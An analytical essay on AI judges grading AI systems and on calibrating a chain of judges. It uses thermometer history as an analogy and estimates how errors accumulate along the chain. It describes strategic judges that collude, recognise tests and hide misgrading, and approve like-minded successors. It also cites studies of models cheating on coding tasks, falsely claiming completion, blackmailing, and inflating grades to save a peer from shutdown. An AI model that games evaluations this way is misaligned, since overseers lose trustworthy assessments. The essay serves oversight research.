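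Reading the discussion alone would have caught few collusion attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the preferred option in public before the vote. When judges grade separately, there is no discussion to read. Probes require access to each model's activations, which developers usually lack for another company's commercial model.

### Whether judges from different developers are independent

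Some kinds of agreement are more informative when the judges come from several developers. If a flaw in one company's training gave its judge an unwanted goal, another company's judge might not share that goal. Judges' preferences for models from their own family can also partly cancel out. When a panel with one GPT judge and one Claude judge compares a GPT model with a Claude model, each judge favours the model from its own family. A system whose developer has no judge on the panel gets no such advantage, so even a balanced panel can be biased against it.

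Using judges from different developers does much less to remove shared errors. The nine judges that amounted to about two votes came from seven families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that when judges shared a prompt, mixing families did not by itself make their errors independent. Mixing families can still be better than asking one model repeatedly. In the same study, the correlation between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model was at least 0.94 on one benchmark, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

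Suppose a mixed panel reduces the shared portion of each judge's misses from a half to a fifth. The chance that all three judges miss the same fault falls from 5% to about 2%, which is still 20 times the figure for independent judges. If models protect whatever they grade, including humans, as the replication suggests, judges from different developers might also share that tendency.

It is therefore better to measure how often judges fail together than to count how many developers they come from. The developer can give every judge the same faulty check items and count the faults that no judge catches. If there are none, about 60 items are enough to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1%, as independence would imply for the three judges in the example, takes about 3,000 items. Judges that recognised the check items could also pass this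 test.

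## Calibrating one AI judge with another

The best precedent for bootstrapped calibration, in which accepted judges are used to calibrate new ones, is the history of the thermometer. Investigators built good thermometers with the help of bad ones, without any better instrument to compare them with.

### How thermometers improved without a trusted thermometer

Hasok Chang's work on this began with a circular problem, which he describes in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, you need either the true temperature, which depends on having a thermometer you already trust, or a sound theory of heat, which depends on measurements from such a thermometer. The choice of liquid makes a large difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name,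 gives his figures for three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C.

Chang's solution was epistemic iteration, in which investigators start with an instrument they can't fully justify, use it to learn about heat, and then go back and correct it. People first judged warmth by touch, then made glass tubes in which a liquid rose when things felt warmer. They accepted the tubes because the readings matched what their hands felt, and later used them to correct their sense of touch. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the tube gives a single reading.

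Sometimes the correction can be repeated until the error is negligible. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. The vessel should have started at the temperature of the mixture, which he didn't yet know. According to the NYU notes, Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment. Suppose the right answer is 40°C, the vessel starts at 50°C, and its temperature counts for a tenth of the result. The first reading is 41°C, the second 40.1°C and the third 40.01°C.

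In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared the main types of thermometer. He tested whether thermometers of one type still agreed with each other when he varied how he made them, without trying to prove that any of them was right. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that air thermometers agreed much more closely, staying within about 0.3°C of each other when Regnault changed the density of the air.

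For high temperatures, Regnault chose air thermometers over the less reliable mercury ones, but his air thermometer had mercury thermometers inside it to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. This was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there barely affected the result, and because the two kinds of thermometer agreed well up to about 100°C.

### Why the errors came to light

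Regnault could find errors without knowing the true temperature because they showed up as inconsistent readings. He relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, so if two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong.

It also mattered that no thermometer adjusted itself to hide an error. Crystal expands the same way whether or not a physicist puts ordinary glass next to it. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) argues that people can't assume such straightforward reactions from systems that optimise for something, and compares these systems to a cancer that adapts to a drug by using signalling pathways the drug doesn't block. Similarly, if developers penalised a strategic judge for contradicting another judge, it might learn to agree wherever they compared the two and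 to misgrade elsewhere.

Developers can still use Regnault's method to find honest mistakes. Two judges that give opposite verdicts on the same program can't both be right, and a person or a test can often show which one is wrong. But agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers was, because a strategic judge can choose to agree.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, even among instruments without goals. Regnault's test could not have exposed an error common to all air thermometers. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics rejected his scale. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of the critics' own standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. As with the microscopes mentioned earlier, agreement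 is more convincing when the instruments work differently. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and got about −40°C from all of them, close to the modern value of −38.8°C.

The principle of single value may also fail for some things that judges grade. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* points out that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Some grading questions have one answer, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. But whether a research plan is promising is closer to quality of life, and two judges may disagree about it without either having made a mistake, in which case developers can no longer infer from the disagreement that something is wrong.

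Chang says in the interview that some iterative inquiries converge and others reach a dead end, as the alchemists' attempts to make gold did. He adds that even those that converge don't necessarily lead to the absolute truth.

### A chain of six judges

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a plan of this kind for safety research. Developers start with Agent 0, which they have confirmed isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 then provides the evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that assessing it remains feasible.

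In a similar chain of judges, people might calibrate judge 1 with human labels, then use judge 1's answers to calibrate judge 2, and so on up to judge 6. Each of the six links can add three kinds of fault.

| What each link adds | Effect after six links |
|---|---|
| An independent random error of 2 points | √6 × 2 = 4.9 points |
| The same bias of 2 points | 6 × 2 = 12 points |
| An independent 5% chance that the new judge is strategic and nobody detects it | 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% chance of at least one strategic judge |

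Random errors partly cancel along the chain, so they grow slowly, but a constant bias adds up with each link. For example, if the check items at every link were a little easier than the real work, each judge could end up 2 points more generous than the one that calibrated it. Bowkis and colleagues think such shared errors are likely, because the agents in a chain share training data, methods and sometimes weights.

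Both of these faults can go into an ordinary uncertainty budget, as they would in a metrological traceability chain, if developers can estimate their size. The 26% can't. (The 5% behind it is only illustrative, and with 1% a link the total would be 6%.)

Suppose judge 6 gives a system 80 points out of 100. If no judge in the chain is strategic or biased, the true score is about 80, give or take 5. If one of them is strategic and has inflated the result by 40 points, the true score is about 40. Combining the two cases gives a single estimate of 69 with a standard deviation of 18. A true score of 69 is unlikely in either case, so even with its wider error bar, the combined estimate is centered on a score that is almost certainly wrong.

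The 40 points are also invented. An error bar is useful for a kitchen scale because the scale's past errors are a fair guide to its next one. If a judge saves its misreports for important cases, its past errors on other cases don't show how far off it will be on those. It is more honest to report two statements: the score is 80 ± 5 if every judge graded in good faith, and there is about a 26% chance that at least one didn't.

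### How a strategic judge can approve the next one

Calibration gives each judge influence over its successor. Judge 3 provides the reference answers used to score candidates for judge 4. If judge 3 is strategic, it could choose answers that make a candidate with the same goal look accurate and an honest candidate look inaccurate. Developers who picked the higher-scoring candidate would then pick the one that shares judge 3's goal.

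The chances are then no longer independent. Suppose an honest judge still has a 5% chance of being followed by a strategic one, but a strategic judge is followed by another 90% of the time. The chance that the chain contains at least one strategic judge remains 26%, because the first strategic judge always follows an honest one. But developers rely on judge 6 for the final verdicts, and the chance that it is strategic rises from 5% to 21%.

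An honest successor doesn't solve the problem either, because an error that began as one judge's strategy can persist through later judges that have no goal. Suppose judge 3 labels ten faulty programs as sound. Judge 4 correctly rejects them, but the developers check it against judge 3's labels and record ten false alarms. If they retrain judge 4 to match those labels, it learns to pass the faults, and judge 5 then learns to do the same from judge 4's labels.

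Scientists used later thermometers to correct earlier ones. Developers can try the same with AI judges by having judge 4 regrade some of the work that judge 3 graded and asking people to settle the disagreements. This should find many honest mistakes. It would fail if judge 4 had learned judge 3's errors, or if the disputed work were too hard for people to grade.

### The case that passed checks prove too little

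*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) sorts tests by the assumption each one needs. In the simplest kind, people ask a model questions and look at its answers. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that people can trust such a test only if they have reason to believe the model isn't gaming it, and that this reason can't come from other tests of the same kind. He thinks they would probably have to believe that the model has no awareness of its situation.

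This is a serious problem for the chain, because every link is a test of the simplest kind. Developers need an outside reason to trust judge 2, another for judge 3, and so on. If they had those reasons, the chain would add little to them.

Disguising the tests better might not be enough. Hubinger argues that a cautious model has an advantage over its testers, because some things are easier to recognise than to produce. The model could treat everything as a test until it sees evidence that no tester could fake.

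Models have also become better at recognising tests since Hubinger wrote. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested in 1–2% of cases, and some experimental models in 20.6%. It also reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it, as we would expect if models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

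None of this makes a strategic judge likely, and passed checks still count in a judge's favour if it fails to recognise some of them as checks. A judge as cautious as the one Hubinger describes would also grade real work honestly whenever it lacked conclusive signs that the work was real, which might be nearly always. This is less reassuring in a chain of judges, where a single verdict on a successor can matter more than all the routine grading.

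### The case for checks designed to catch a cheat

People often rely on work from someone they don't trust, provided they can check it thoroughly. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A manager's code review might catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. She can rely on that review if she has good evidence that her employee isn't hiding anything; otherwise it has to be good enough to catch sabotage. Carlsmith notes that scientists have a good record of evaluating each other's work, but mostly in cases where their colleagues weren't trying to sabotage it.

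He nevertheless thinks that developers could, as a last resort, get useful safety research from scheming AIs. The developers would need checks strong enough to confirm that the work is good and unsabotaged, ways to make the AIs use their full ability, and barriers against other kinds of harm. He finds the idea scary and says developers should do this only until the research lets them rule out scheming.

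Training could make such checks more powerful. The talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* expresses the hope that a scheming model couldn't behave well in training and badly afterwards if it faced the same kind of cases in both. For a judge, this would mean training it on randomly chosen verdicts from its real work, so that each misreport the developers found would make the next one less likely. Hubinger agrees that training makes it hard for a model to fake inability. But he regards tests that rely on training as evidence of what a model can do when trained to do it, and developers also need to know what a judge will do by default.

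The method is strongest where people have trusted answers, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments and mathematics than about arguments that nobody can test. But a chain of judges is meant to reach work for which people have no answers. By judge 4, even a well-disguised check is only as good as the answers judge 3 supplied. Checks designed to catch a cheating judge can therefore make the early links much safer, but the later links still need answers from outside the chain.

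### The case that present judges are not strategic enough

Carlsmith wrote in April 2025 that he thought it "quite unlikely" that the models of the time were scheming. He adds that if models that can do expert research arrive soon, they may be built in much the same way and may not scheme either. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

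Researchers also dispute how much the experiments on scheming show. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers criticism from the UK AI Security Institute and the replies to it. In one study, models resorted to blackmail. A researcher who worked on it acknowledges that the scenario removed alternatives until the harmful act looked like the best option, but says the model could always have accepted being replaced. Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says the team emphasized that it was a stress test and not normal use.

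On this view, developers should focus on the errors they can already measure, such as shared mistakes and habitual leniency. That seems right for routine grading today, since the study of stated stakes found only small and inconsistent shifts in judges' verdicts, and nobody has shown a judge pursuing a goal in ordinary use.

It is a weaker argument for trusting a long chain of judges. Carlsmith's estimate is eighteen months old, and some models have since inflated another model's grades to save it from shutdown in the peer-preservation experiments, although the scenarios were artificial. Misbehaviour that people have caught is also bound to look easier to catch than misbehaviour in general. Most importantly, the later judges in the chain would be more capable than any of today's, so evidence about present models mainly supports trusting the first link.

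### Labelling live verdicts afterwards

Random audits of verdicts that the judge has already given, as described earlier, restore both resemblance and the transfer condition.

The supply of trusted labels limits these audits. If judge 3 labels the sample of judge 4's verdicts, the audit shows only whether the two agree. People should therefore audit every judge in the chain whose work they can still assess, not only judge 1. If they could calibrate judge 3 directly, the chain from them to judge 6 would have four links instead of six, and the chance of at least one strategic judge would fall from 26% to 19%.

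Audits also find errors only after they have been made. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most sciences can tolerate this because later work exposes earlier mistakes, whereas an overly favourable safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Developers could reduce this risk by waiting for a new judge to be audited before they use it to calibrate another.

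### Answers that depend on no judge

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a simple program can check every step. The program gives the same result regardless of who wrote the proof or what happens afterward. Running code and waiting for a forecast to come true can also provide answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. These sources restore the independence premise, since neither the judge nor its predecessor controls the answer. They can also exceed human ability, because a program can check a proof that no person could follow.

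Each source has limitations. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Tests of code can have loopholes, which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited in METR's evaluation. Outcomes can take years to observe. And a judge that is accurate on proofs may not be accurate on essays, so developers would again be relying on the resemblance between tasks.

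The work that matters most for safety may have no such answers. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that developers can ultimately measure an AI's capabilities by something as objective as revenue, while judgements of alignment rest on fallible people. Carlsmith partly agrees. He expects particular trouble with what he calls conceptual research, including overall safety cases, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. But he thinks that doing a lot of testable research first could improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

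One such experiment would rehearse the whole chain. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose tasks that only experts can check. On such tasks, developers could have non-experts calibrate judge 1, run the chain to judge 6, and ask experts to grade the final verdicts. This would measure the accumulated bias directly instead of estimating it link by link. A strategic judge might behave well in the rehearsal, so a good result would be better evidence about honest errors than about strategic behavior.

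### Looking inside the judge

If developers could read a judge's intentions from its activations, they would not have to infer them from its verdicts. They could check whether it computes the same thing during a test and in use, as the transfer condition requires. Hubinger favours evaluations of this kind and suggests monitoring a model throughout training to prevent deception from developing. Developers could also look for the kind of inconsistency that Regnault used. If a judge passed an answer that its activations indicated was wrong, they would need to explain the discrepancy.

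However, the method for reading activations is itself an instrument that needs calibration. Developers would need judges known to be strategic, and so far they have only models that researchers trained or instructed to misbehave. The collusion probes described earlier did well on such models partly because they had learned to recognise the instruction. Hubinger said in 2023 that nobody knew how to measure how well people understand a model. Carlsmith says that a sufficiently capable AI might be able to manipulate its own internal states, in which case even evidence from activations would depend on the judge's cooperation.

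### Judges too weak to recognise a test

A judge that can't tell a check from real work can't behave well only during checks. Using weak judges therefore protects the transfer condition even if nobody knows the judges' goals. Carlsmith doubts that all research tasks need an AI with much awareness of its situation, and many grading tasks may not need one either. A judge that sees only one function and its specification has little evidence about whether it is being checked.

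Developers would have to confirm that the judge really is too weak, and asking it isn't enough. They could use another of Hubinger's kinds of test, training a copy of the judge to tell check items from real ones on half of the items and testing it on the rest. If the copy did no better than guessing, the original probably couldn't tell them apart either. A copy could fake failure only if it could resist its own training, which Hubinger expects to be difficult until models are well beyond human ability. The result would apply only to the kinds of item tested, and a judge might still react to a cue without being able to use it to sort the items.

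Weak judges also make more mistakes and are easier for the graded systems to exploit. A chain must eventually include more capable judges to grade work that people can't. Developers could repeat the sorting test with a copy of each new judge. From the first judge whose copy succeeds onward, passing a recognisable check is no longer good evidence, and developers would need audits, independent answers or internal readings instead.
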